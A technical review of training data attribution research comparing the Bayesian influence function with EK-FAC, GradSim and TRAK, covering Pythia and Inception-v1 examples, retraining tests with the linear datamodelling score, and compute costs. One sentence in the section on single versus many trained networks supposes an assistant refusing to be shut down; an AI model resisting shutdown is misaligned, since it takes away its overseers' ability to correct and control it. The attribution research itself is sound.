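### Word pairs and whole passages in Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B to compute token scores for texts from the Pile. Many of the strongest correlations were between words with related meanings. "She" matched the French "elle", "3" matched "three", and "objectives" matched "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Other matches linked countries, years, technical terms or words of the same part of speech. "3" and "three" share no characters, so the correlations reflect more than shared spelling.

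The results for whole passages were much less convincing. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training texts against a query from the study by Grosse and colleagues, in which an assistant describes its objective function as helping humans. The texts that the BIF and EK-FAC ranked highest were not obviously relevant. Kreer and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was too small, 400 texts were too few, and their EK-FAC software had to combine the scores for the whole answer.

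Much of the BIF of the top texts came from overlapping tokens. Full stops correlated with full stops, "service" with "services" and "serving", and "my" with "myself". In one text, the words "for" and "to" contributed most of the influence. Grosse and colleagues had also found that shared words dominate in small models. Common tokens occur in so many pairs that their total can outweigh a few meaningful matches. This failure matters more than the readable word pairs because anyone who wants to know where a refusal came from needs a ranking of passages.

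The BIF's one advantage in this comparison was that its results were more consistent, even when its settings changed. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with identical settings sometimes gave different results.

### Lemons, oranges and the sign of influence

The BIF and EK-FAC agreed better on images. Kreer and colleagues applied both methods to Inception-v1, and in three of their four detailed examples, both ranked the same training image first. The top images usually looked like the query and had the same label, but some came from related classes. Oranges and apples ranked highly for a lemon, a camera and household appliances for a rotary phone, and other wire-haired dogs for a fox terrier. Kreer and colleagues conjecture that networks learn broad categories before fine distinctions, so that training on a photograph of any fruit makes all fruit labels more probable.

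The BIF's lowest-ranked images were harder to interpret than EK-FAC's. The BIF's lowest scores were typically about a tenth the size of its highest, while EK-FAC's lowest and highest scores were often similar in size. Unrelated images should have correlations near zero, so small scores can be expected to look arbitrary, but this doesn't explain why the BIF found so few strongly harmful images.

The trace term in the earlier expansion of the BIF may be part of the reason. If the losses on two images both curve upwards in every direction, this term is negative whatever the images show, so it makes each image look helpful to the other. It could hide some of the harm that would be visible from the first-order term alone.

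The two methods also gave some scores opposite signs, as with the oranges and the lemon described earlier and in a similar example with seabirds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both methods are right at different resolutions. If so, the sampler settings they used may be too coarse, which would also explain the lack of strongly harmful images.

In an experiment that bears on this hypothesis, Adam and colleagues varied the localization strength γ for the same network, keeping nβ at 20 and the burn-in at 2,000 steps. With γ at 100, the images most correlated with a given image tended to share its average colour. With γ at 1,300, the colour effect was much weaker, and the most correlated images were more likely to belong to nearby categories in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its labels.

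The setting therefore changes what kind of similarity the scores measure, but not quite as the hypothesis predicts. Lowering γ reduces the implied damping, here from 65 to 5, which should reveal finer distinctions such as the one between lemons and oranges, but the scores instead reflected similarity in colour. Weak localization also lets the draws move further from the trained network, so the sampled networks may process images differently. Adam and colleagues do not report whether the sign changed for particular pairs of classes.

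Kreer and colleagues propose varying γ and nβ and watching the sign of the oranges' score. This test would be more informative if EK-FAC were also run at the same damping, γ/(nβ). If both methods changed sign at similar values, ordinary damping would explain the disagreement. If only the BIF changed sign, the cause could be either higher-order effects or errors in EK-FAC's approximation. Retraining with extra photographs of oranges would show which sign is right for a training run.

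### Mapping inputs with the loss kernel

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is the same covariance matrix without the minus sign. It treats training examples and queries alike, and it can include inputs the network has never seen. Adam and colleagues use it to study which inputs depend on the same parts of the network.

The reasoning starts from the extreme case of a network that performs two tasks with two separate sets of weights. The training loss is then a function of the first set plus a function of the second, and the penalty on distance from the trained weights splits in the same way. The local posterior density is therefore a product of two densities, one for each set, so the two sets vary independently. As a result, the loss on any input from one task has zero covariance with the loss on any input from the other.

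To test this, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Each task had its own set of tokens. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. Covariances between the tasks were tightly concentrated around zero, and covariances within a task were much larger. On a map that placed strongly correlated problems close together, addition and division formed separate clusters. A small third cluster contained the divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero.

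This agrees with the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the tasks use separate weights, because covariances can be zero for other reasons. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to check. The tasks had no tokens in common, and the divisions of zero all have the same first number and answer, so comparing the tokens alone could have produced the same three groups.

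The ImageNet map is more informative. It shows 10,000 validation images, which Inception-v1 had not trained on. Animals and objects form two large regions with fruit and vegetables between them, and dogs, birds and musical instruments form smaller groups. An image's nearest neighbours were more likely than chance to share its WordNet categories, even after Adam and colleagues excluded neighbours with the same label.

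Adam and colleagues excluded pairs of images with the same label because their losses move together even in an untrained network. Random changes to the weights in the final layer raise or lower the losses of all images with the same label together, whether or not the network has learned anything about them. Ten steps of sampling in an untrained network were enough to recover every image's label perfectly from the correlations. With same-label pairs excluded, the map of an untrained network had almost no structure, so the categories on the later map must come from training.

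The same effect weakens some of the evidence for the BIF. If the top images for a fox terrier are other fox terriers, the shared label could explain much of the match. The oranges that match a lemon are better evidence of something the model learned, because their label is different.

### Susceptibilities and their clusters

The susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues replace the query loss with the model's average loss, and the sampling varies only one component's parameters, such as those of an attention head. The change in the training data can be as small as extra weight on a single token in its context. Repeating the calculation for every head, with a separate sampling run for each, gives each token a list of numbers that describes how the heads respond to it.

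After one subtracts a head's average score over all tokens, a negative score for a token means that changes to the head that improve the model overall also tend to make that token more probable. Baker and colleagues then say that the head *expresses* the token. A positive score means that those changes tend to make the token less probable, and the head *suppresses* it.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of their small transformer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The first pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

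The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences, so after the phrase "Prior Art" has appeared once, it helps the model predict "Art" when "Prior" appears again. Earlier work had identified the heads involved, so the result can be checked against an independent answer, which makes it stronger evidence than a list that looks sensible. The same separation appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

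In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to the 45 with the most similar responses, and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They found 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

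Many clusters group tokens by their role in context. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks for emphasis, and most opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, can also share a cluster. Most of the patterns concern grammar, punctuation, mathematics and code, as one might expect from such a small model.

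Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens they checked. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Clustering produced only 241 to 358 clusters in larger models, although the original clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

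They also ran a control that would be useful for the BIF, setting nβ to zero so that the training loss had no effect on the draws and the sampler only added random noise to the trained weights. This produced 288 clusters, which were smaller on average and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters.

The shape of the training loss therefore matters, although noise alone still produces more than half as many clusters. The main runs used nβ = 3 and γ = 300, an implied damping of 100, as in the ImageNet experiments with the BIF. The difference from the control is evidence that the training loss can still affect results at such high damping.

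### Would a similarity search find the same examples?

Kreer and colleagues do not compare their readable examples with the results of a plain similarity search. Standard methods for representing words as lists of numbers can also link "3" with "three", and an image search can find terriers that look alike, both without access to the network being studied. Similarity can be hard to outperform, as Tailor and colleagues showed with their planted images.

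A readable match is still evidence that the scores are not just noise. If the match doesn't depend on a shared label, it also suggests that the network has learned a relationship that people recognise. But it doesn't show that the network learned its behaviour from the matching example. The loss kernel gives equally readable matches between validation images, and the network learned nothing from those. A score estimates the effect of giving an example more weight, which can be large even if the example was never in the training set.

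A match that people can't interpret may still be correct, because a network may use relationships that people don't notice. Choosing sampler settings because they give interpretable lists could therefore turn an attribution method into a similarity search that takes a lot of compute.

The most informative examples are the ones where influence and similarity disagree. One could rank the same candidates by the BIF, by the similarity of their text or images, and by a version of the BIF with nβ set to zero, then retrain without the examples that only the full BIF ranks highly. If the query loss rose more than it does after removing the same number of merely similar examples, the BIF would provide information that similarity alone does not.

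## Accuracy tested by retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if its training data were different. The direct way to check the prediction is to change the data, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of compute and gives noisy measurements, so researchers usually retrain on random subsets and summarise the results with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK.

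### How the score works

For a single query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted effect on the query loss.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted effect and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

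The LDS is the average of these correlations over all queries. A method with an LDS of 1 always puts the subsets in the right order, and random scores have an LDS of about 0.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have influences of −0.5, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.3 on a query loss, and someone trains a network on each of four pairs of these examples.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual query loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
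|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | +0.1 | 1.3 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | +0.4 | 1.9 | 4 | 4 |

The method puts two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the correlation, so a method can have a perfect LDS and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

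Step 3 assumes that the effects of separate examples add up. First-order influence implies this for small changes in the examples' weights, but leaving out half the data is a large change. Random subsets also rarely test the effect of removing a whole group of near-duplicates. If a corpus contains five copies of a passage, a random half omits all five only about 3% of the time. Because every example in a subset contributes to the sum, thousands of small scores can affect it more than the few top scores that people read.

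Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the training data. They trained five networks on each subset and averaged their outputs, because two networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently. They also described an upper reference point called a datamodel, which uses regression to fit the scores directly to the results of retraining. This can require training tens of thousands of networks.

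### Comparing subsets or comparing queries

Park and colleagues define the score as a correlation across subsets for a fixed query. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print instead fixes the subset and correlates across queries. The two versions give opposite answers in the following invented example. Each cell shows the actual loss, with the method's prediction in brackets.

| Query | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 |
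|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 (−0.3) | 0.2 (−0.2) | 0.3 (−0.1) |
| Medium | 1.0 (−0.6) | 1.1 (−0.5) | 1.2 (−0.4) |
| Hard | 2.0 (−0.9) | 2.1 (−0.8) | 2.2 (−0.7) |

The predictions rank the subsets perfectly within each row, so the original LDS is 1. Within each column, the prediction is lowest where the loss is highest, so the correlation over queries is −1. Real scores could follow this pattern, because hard queries tend to have large gradients, which give helpful examples large negative scores. If every score had the opposite sign, the correlation over queries would be 1 even though every prediction about the training data would be wrong.

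The printed formula may just be a notation error. Kreer and colleagues take the measure from Park and colleagues and describe it in words that fit the original definition. If they did correlate over queries, their results would partly measure which queries are hard and would not be comparable with LDS values in other papers. Anyone with the recorded losses could calculate both versions without training another network.

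### Image classification on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, GradSim and TRAK on ResNet-9, an image classifier with 1,972,792 parameters. They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a short warm-up. They chose an attribution set (the images whose influence they would score) from the other 47,500 and varied its size. They then trained 100 networks from fresh weights on random subsets of the attribution set and measured the losses on all 10,000 test images. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

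The BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well. The BIF had a slightly higher LDS when the attribution set was small. EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS when the set was large, but that difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently did better than GradSim and TRAK. Kreer and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them.

Kreer and colleagues describe their results as state of the art in their abstract, which is fair if it means a tie with EK-FAC on this task. Their comparison omits some strong competitors, such as ASTRA and the methods that differentiate through training. In an earlier workshop poster, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues were more reserved, reporting that EK-FAC still coped better with growing amounts of data.

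The win over TRAK means little because Kreer and colleagues ran TRAK on a single network, without its usual averaging over several, to match the conditions for the BIF and EK-FAC. They say that averaging might improve TRAK's scores and that they included it mainly for reference.

The win over GradSim matters more because it suggests that the BIF contains useful information GradSim lacks, even though the sampler settings imply very heavy damping.

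The reason the BIF did better than EK-FAC on small attribution sets is less clear. Kreer and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects, which only the BIF can detect, may explain it, but they acknowledge that the cause could be errors in EK-FAC's approximation or some more mundane difference. One such difference is that EK-FAC was run with almost no damping. Running it with the damping that the BIF's settings imply would show how much of the advantage comes from damping alone.

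### Very short retraining runs

The network that produced the scores went through the data eight times, while each network retrained to check the predictions went through its subset once. With batches of 1,024 images, eight passes through 47,500 images take about 370 updates.

When Kreer and colleagues varied the sampler settings, they used an attribution set of 4,750 images and retrained on 10% or 30% of it (475 or 1,425 images). If the batch size stayed at 1,024, a pass through 475 images takes one update and a pass through 1,425 takes two, so the smallest runs would consist of one gradient descent step after the warm-up.

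In a single training step, each image adds its own gradient to the update, so the images' effects on the weights add up exactly. This could explain why every method's LDS improved as the attribution set shrank. Kreer and colleagues instead suggest that removing a few images from a small set makes a larger relative change. Varying the size of the attribution set while keeping the number of updates fixed could separate the two explanations.

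The short runs also make it surprising that the predictions work. The scores describe small changes of weight around a network trained on 47,500 images, and the smallest runs use 1% of those images. Most of the missing images are missing from every run, so their absence doesn't directly affect the ranking of the subsets, but it produces a very different network. A good LDS here is evidence that the scores capture relationships between images that already matter early in training. It is weaker evidence about how particular images affect a fully trained network.

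### Large differences between seeds

The LDS varied substantially between seeds, but the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim agreed with one another within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is not a reliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effects of individual examples.

GradSim involves no sampling, but its scores varied in the same way, so sampler noise can't be the main cause. The cause must be something the methods share, such as the attributed network, the choice of subsets or the retrained networks. Kreer and colleagues trained only one network per subset, while Park and colleagues had trained five.

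Training noise limits how high the LDS can be. Suppose the loss of a retrained network is the sum of a part that depends on its training subset and a random part with four times the variance. A method that predicts the first part perfectly then has a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the losses of individual networks. Averaging the losses of five networks per subset would raise the correlation to about 0.75. A low LDS can therefore result from a poor method or from noisy retraining.

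Using 10,000 queries doesn't necessarily remove the noise. If one network happens to train well, its losses are probably lower on most of the test images, which shifts the correlations for many queries together. Training a second network on each subset would show how much this matters. The correlation between the two networks' losses estimates how much of the variation comes from the subset, and its square root is the highest correlation any attribution method could be expected to reach.

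The methods' scores rise and fall together across seeds, so comparing them within each seed is more informative than checking whether their error bars overlap. But five seeds are too few to show which of two similar methods is better. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all five seeds in an average of one in 16 experiments.

### Fine-tuning a language model

The BIF did much worse when Kreer and colleagues tested it on Pythia-14M. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 1,024 tokens long. They fine-tuned 100 copies on random halves of this set and predicted the copies' losses on 256 other sequences.

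| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's best LDS from a wide search over sampler settings is half of EK-FAC's. The search selected settings by their LDS, so the same settings could do worse on new data. Kreer and colleagues report no result for TRAK because they knew of no public implementation for large language models.

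The BIF's lower score probably reflects a real difference, even though the standard deviations are as large as the score itself. The small gap between EK-FAC and GradSim is less certain. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 256 queries, they are about what chance would produce, since a rank correlation over 100 networks has a standard error of about 0.1. The average over all the queries is more precise than a single query's correlation, although not 16 times as precise, because every query uses the same 100 networks. All three methods were also tested on the same networks, so much of the noise cancels in comparisons between them.

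Kreer and colleagues argue that the deficit arises because sampling practice in language models is immature, not because it is fundamental to the method. They expect better samplers to close the gap.

If random error in the scores is the main problem, more draws should raise the LDS, which is easy to test. Suppose the BIF would match EK-FAC's 0.221 with unlimited draws. Random error would then have to halve the correlation to about 0.11, which happens when the error in the predictions has three times the variance of the signal. Four times as many independent draws would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the LDS to about 0.17. If the LDS stayed near 0.11, more sampling of the same kind would not help.

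The design of the test suggests two other explanations. One is that Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed every weight. EK-FAC and GradSim cover the feed-forward linear layers as well as the attention layers. Restricting EK-FAC to the attention layers would show how much leaving out the other layers lowers the LDS. If its LDS also fell to about 0.11, freezing the other weights during sampling would be enough to explain the result.

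The sampler may also explore too large a region. Each fine-tuning run uses half of 4,096 sequences in batches of 256, so it makes only eight updates. At the learning rate that Kreer and colleagues used, these updates can move a weight by at most about 0.0002. The sampler's settings allow a weight to vary by about 0.004 in a flat direction, some twenty times as far. The losses are almost linear over the small distance that fine-tuning covers, so gradients at the starting point should predict its results fairly well. In this test, the BIF's sensitivity to the wider landscape, which is supposed to be its advantage, may only add variation unrelated to the outcome.

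If that is the cause, even a perfect sampler would give a low LDS at these settings. Much stronger localization would help, but it would also bring the BIF closer to GradSim. A longer fine-tuning run would be a fairer test of whether the higher-order effects are useful.

Kreer and colleagues describe the sequence scores behind these results as correlations. This is worth checking because correlations, unlike covariances, don't estimate the size of an effect, so their sum doesn't predict the combined effect of a subset.

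### One trained network or many

In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (2023), Elisa Nguyen, Minjoon Seo and Seong Joon Oh treated the effect of a training example as a random quantity that varies between training runs. They found that noise from initial weights and batch composition often outweighed the effect of a single example. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect were rare, and they argued that attribution is reliable only for such pairs.

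Measuring small effects directly requires training many networks. Suppose that a query loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing an example raises the average loss by 0.01. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.005 would require training 800 networks with the example and 800 without it.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) includes the variation between training runs in what attribution should predict. Training with random initial weights and data order produces a distribution of networks, and the aim is to predict how that distribution changes when the data change. One can measure the change by, for example, the shift in average loss or a distance between the two distributions.

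They also used this framework to justify classical influence functions. Under certain assumptions, if an example's effect is traced through every step of training and training continues indefinitely, the result approaches the classical formula with perfectly flat directions left out. This justification doesn't require a unique global minimum, but it does assume that training settles at a local one.

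In this framework, the BIF predicts the shift in the posterior average, but the covariance formula can also capture changes in spread. If removing some data would leave half of the retrained networks with a much lower query loss and half with a much higher one, the average might not change. Replacing φ with its squared deviation from the posterior mean gives the rate at which the variance changes, without further draws.

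It is less clear that the posterior resembles the networks that repeated training would produce. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to have a good LDS because they hypothesise that stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference, and they cite earlier work in support. But the LDS uses networks trained from fresh weights, which can end up far apart, while the local posterior covers only weights near those of one network. The spread of the local posterior also depends on γ and nβ, which the analyst chooses, whereas the spread of retrained networks depends on the training procedure.

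The hypothesis could be tested without removing any data, by training a few hundred networks on the full data set with different seeds and recording each network's losses on the training examples and queries. If training sampled from the posterior, these networks could serve as the draws. The covariance across networks between a training example's loss and a query's loss would then be an influence score for the training procedure as a whole. Comparing these scores with the local BIF would show whether sampling near one network is an adequate substitute for training many.

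The right target depends on the question. The average over many networks suits someone choosing data for a future model, who wants to know the effect on a typical training run. Someone investigating why a particular assistant refused to be shut down may find that the refusal depends partly on the seed. Park and colleagues point out that the training data can't explain differences that come only from the seed.

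### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to create cases where the relevant training data are known. They removed every sentence containing a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, from the training corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then looked for test questions that only the first model answered correctly. For these questions, a good attribution method should give high scores to the removed sentences.

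The grammatical tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in the construction being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence, and also by that influence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction should cancel the influence of everything the two sentences share. The study covered four constructions and used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with 5 million candidate training sentences.

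The facts came from a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Most were too rare in the main corpus for a model to learn. Only 601 appeared more than ten times, and a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens answered 3.6% of the questions correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained another model on Wikipedia for this part.

They found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the target property. How many were relevant, and in what way, varied with the property, the model's size and the attribution method. Earlier results on facts were also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

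This design tests the top of the list, which the LDS does not test directly. But a high score for a sentence without the property is not always a mistake, because models can learn a construction indirectly from related ones. Chance also affects which questions count. If both models guess between two sentences, there is a one-in-four chance that the full model will be right and the filtered one wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues call their criterion loose but report that stricter ones did not substantially change their conclusions. They tested only classical methods, not the BIF.

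### Changing the weight of influential examples

Another retraining test checks whether the examples at the top and bottom of an influence ranking have the predicted effects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* applies this test to abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or discourage abstention in four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then deleted selected examples or doubled their weight, changing 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting point with the same data order.

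The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Trying other weights did not produce a steady relationship between the size of the change and its effect. When the researchers instead rewrote the answers in the selected examples, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and much more than when they rewrote answers in randomly chosen examples.

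Influence scores predict the effect of giving an example's original answer more or less weight. Rewriting the answer gives the example a new gradient, so its success doesn't confirm the scores, though it does suggest that the ranking finds examples that matter to the behaviour. Deletion and doubling, which failed, test the scores more directly. That test is still imperfect, because the scores predict the log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 target questions, whereas the researchers measured how often the models abstained on other questions. Small changes in probability may not change any answers.

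The result suggests that a method with a positive LDS can rank random halves of the data somewhat better than chance and still fail to identify a small set of examples whose removal changes a particular behaviour. These runs used examples chosen by EK-FAC, so they don't show whether the BIF would have chosen better ones.

### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the scores of 12 methods with one another instead of with retraining results. The methods, which did not include the BIF, used four kinds of information: gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. The comparison covered five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models.

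Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, while those that used different kinds agreed little, to a degree that varied by task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different methods often perform similarly in applications because they agree on which of two documents is more important, even though their full rankings differ.

The measure behind this suggestion is how often the difference between one method's scores for two random documents predicts which of them another method ranks higher. When the prediction uses only that difference, its accuracy is almost exactly (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders). An accuracy of 65% therefore corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.3, and isn't necessarily evidence of agreement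 that the correlation misses.

A direct comparison of this sort would still be useful for the BIF and EK-FAC, because similar LDS values do not imply similar scores. If two methods' predictions each have a correlation of 0.2 with the results of retraining, the correlation between the two sets of predictions can be anywhere from −0.92 to 1. The agreement within seeds on CIFAR-10 makes it likely that the BIF and EK-FAC have much in common, but only comparing their rankings would show whether they identify the same images. If they mostly made different errors, the average of their scores could predict the results of retraining better than either method alone.

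### Independent replication

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the BIF's retraining tests. Other researchers have started to use the method, but for new purposes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, uses the local BIF because it avoids inverting the Hessian, and describes the sample covariance as an unbiased estimate of the local BIF. The estimate is unbiased only if the draws come from the local posterior, and Kreer and colleagues suspect that theirs did not in the language-model test.

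The direct evidence on accuracy therefore comes from one research group and two small networks, with about 2 million and 14 million parameters. A replication at this scale would take modest compute. The most useful version would train several networks on each subset, give the attributed and retrained networks the same amount of training, and choose the sampler settings on subsets not used for the final score.

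## Cost in time and memory compared with classical methods

On CIFAR-10, the BIF and EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining about equally well, so time and memory matter when choosing between them. Computing the BIF requires running the network on every training example and query for each draw of the parameters. Most of the time in EK-FAC goes to fitting an approximation to the Hessian. Scoring then requires only gradients and inner products.

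### The cost formulas

Kreer and colleagues compare the methods using formulas that omit constant factors. Let n be the number of training examples to score, q the number of queries, d the number of parameters, N the total number of draws over all chains, and F the number of samples used to fit EK-FAC. The sums run over the network's layers, each with d_in inputs and d_out outputs.

| | Local BIF | EK-FAC |
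|---|---|---|
| Time to fit | none | F·d + Σ(d_in³ + d_out³) |
| Time to score | N(n + q)·d | n·q·d |
| Extra memory | N(n + q) | Σ(d_in² + d_out²) |

The BIF's cost comes from forward passes, which compute the network's predictions and losses, with one pass per example per draw. The sampler also computes the gradient of one minibatch per step, which the formula omits. Fitting EK-FAC requires computing the gradients of F samples and then the eigenvectors of two matrices per layer, which is where the cubic terms come from.

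The formula for EK-FAC's scoring time assumes that the software recomputes the training gradients for every query. A program can instead compute each training gradient once and compare it with all the queries. For a text of 512 tokens, computing a gradient takes roughly 1,500 times as much arithmetic as the inner product that compares it with a query, so extra queries add little time. *dattri-LLM* reports that Kronfluence, the EK-FAC software that Kreer and colleagues used, took 347 seconds for one query and 360 seconds for 16, with a model of 410 million parameters and 1,024 training sequences.

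The BIF needs extra memory to store the loss traces. If N is very large, the program can keep running totals for each pair of examples instead. EK-FAC's extra memory holds matrices for each layer, and the size of these matrices depends on the model, not on the number of examples.

### The Pythia timing test

Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on the Pythia language models, using one machine with four A100 graphics processors (GPUs). They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, with each sequence cut or padded to 150 tokens. The BIF used four chains of 500 draws.

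Evaluating 418 sequences at each of these 2,000 draws requires 836,000 forward passes. The sampler also computes gradients on 32 sequences per step, or 64,000 in total. A gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so the whole run is equivalent to about 1.03 million forward passes.

Kreer and colleagues fitted the EK-FAC factors on a million samples. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, and both methods had the same peak GPU memory use. EK-FAC fit in memory only with an option that lowers numerical precision and moves some of the work to the CPU. Its saved factors took 41 GiB of disk space for Pythia-2.8B.

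The memory formula accounts for those 41 GiB. The factor matrices for the model's 32 blocks have about 9.6 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrices take 18 GiB, their eigenvectors another 18 GiB, and the corrected eigenvalues about 5 GiB. The model's weights take about 5 GiB, and the BIF's loss traces take about half a gigabyte even if the program records every token's loss separately.

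The number of passes explains much less of the difference in time. EK-FAC goes through its fitting data twice, once to compute the factors and once to correct the eigenvalues. If both passes use all one million samples, computing the gradients takes as much work as six million forward passes, about six times the BIF's total. The rest of the hundredfold gap must come from work outside this count, such as updating the factors, finding eigenvectors and moving data between processors, much of which depends on the software.

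The number of examples used to fit EK-FAC was also a choice. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses 5,000 by default and saves the factors for later runs. With 5,000 examples in the Pythia test, the two fitting passes would take as much compute as 30,000 forward passes, far fewer than the BIF needs. Finding the eigenvectors would take as long as before, so the total time would not fall in proportion to the number of examples. Kreer and colleagues did not test how a smaller fit would affect EK-FAC's scores.

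### How the result depends on the number of examples

On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. Kreer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small size of the network, which makes EK-FAC quick to fit. But the BIF also processed many more examples at each draw, with 57,500 images for the largest attribution set compared with 418 sequences in the Pythia test. Over 400 draws, the images required 23 million forward passes.

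In the Pythia test, each additional training sequence requires 2,000 forward passes with the BIF but only one gradient with EK-FAC. If running time grows in proportion to these counts, the BIF's hundredfold speed advantage disappears at about 50,000 sequences. If faster EK-FAC software reduced that advantage to the sixfold difference in passes, it would disappear at about 2,900 sequences.

For a corpus of a billion sequences, 2,000 draws would require two trillion forward passes. Training on the corpus once takes the equivalent of about three billion forward passes, so attribution would take as much computation as training on it about 670 times. The loss traces would occupy about 8 terabytes, or more than a petabyte if losses were stored separately for each of the 150 tokens in a sequence. Keeping running totals for 18 queries instead would reduce the storage to about 72 gigabytes but would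 not save any forward passes. The BIF is therefore practical for a selected set of examples but not for searching a pretraining corpus.

### Searches, reuse and accuracy

The timings leave out the search for good settings, which Kreer and colleagues acknowledge can take longer than the attribution itself. They found, however, that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings. Their search on CIFAR-10 covered 20 combinations of inverse temperature and localization strength. Twenty full-length trials in the Pythia test would reduce a hundredfold advantage to about fivefold, although shorter trials might be enough.

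The timed chains were also short, covering less than half a relaxation time in flat directions under plain SGLD. A burn-in of five relaxation times would raise the number of forward passes from about 1.0 million to 3.6 million. The increase is moderate because the sampler doesn't need to score the 418 sequences during burn-in. After burn-in, recording losses only at every tenth draw would avoid nine tenths of the scoring passes and might lose little information, because successive draws are so similar.

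EK-FAC is more efficient than the BIF when new queries are added. After the first 18 queries, it can handle another 18 without a new fit, using only the gradients of 418 sequences. The BIF can reuse the training examples' loss traces, but it has to evaluate the new queries at the same parameter settings. Saving all 2,000 settings of Pythia-2.8B would take about 11 terabytes. Repeating the chains with the same random numbers would avoid the storage, but would take computation equivalent to about 228,000 forward passes, compared with about 1,300 for EK-FAC.

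The timing test measures how quickly each method produces scores for a large model. Its largest omission is how long either takes to reach a given accuracy. Kreer and colleagues did not run retraining tests on the large models they timed, because this would have taken too much computation. Their only retraining test on a language model used Pythia-14M, where the BIF's LDS was half of EK-FAC's.

### Newer software for classical methods

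Classical methods have also become faster. *dattri-LLM*, published in September 2026, timed several libraries on a job with 512 training sequences and one query, counting the time for the fit. With a model of 3 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, its EK-FAC implementation processed 116 sequences per second, while Kronfluence processed one. This speed-up is as large as the BIF's advantage in the Pythia test, but the models, hardware and fits differ, so it doesn't show that the BIF's advantage has disappeared.

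Most of the gain comes from compression. The *dattri-LLM* version used random projections to shrink each layer's factors to 64 by 64, while Kronfluence used full-sized factors. When both used full-sized factors on the 410-million-parameter model, *dattri-LLM* took 223 seconds and Kronfluence took 347.

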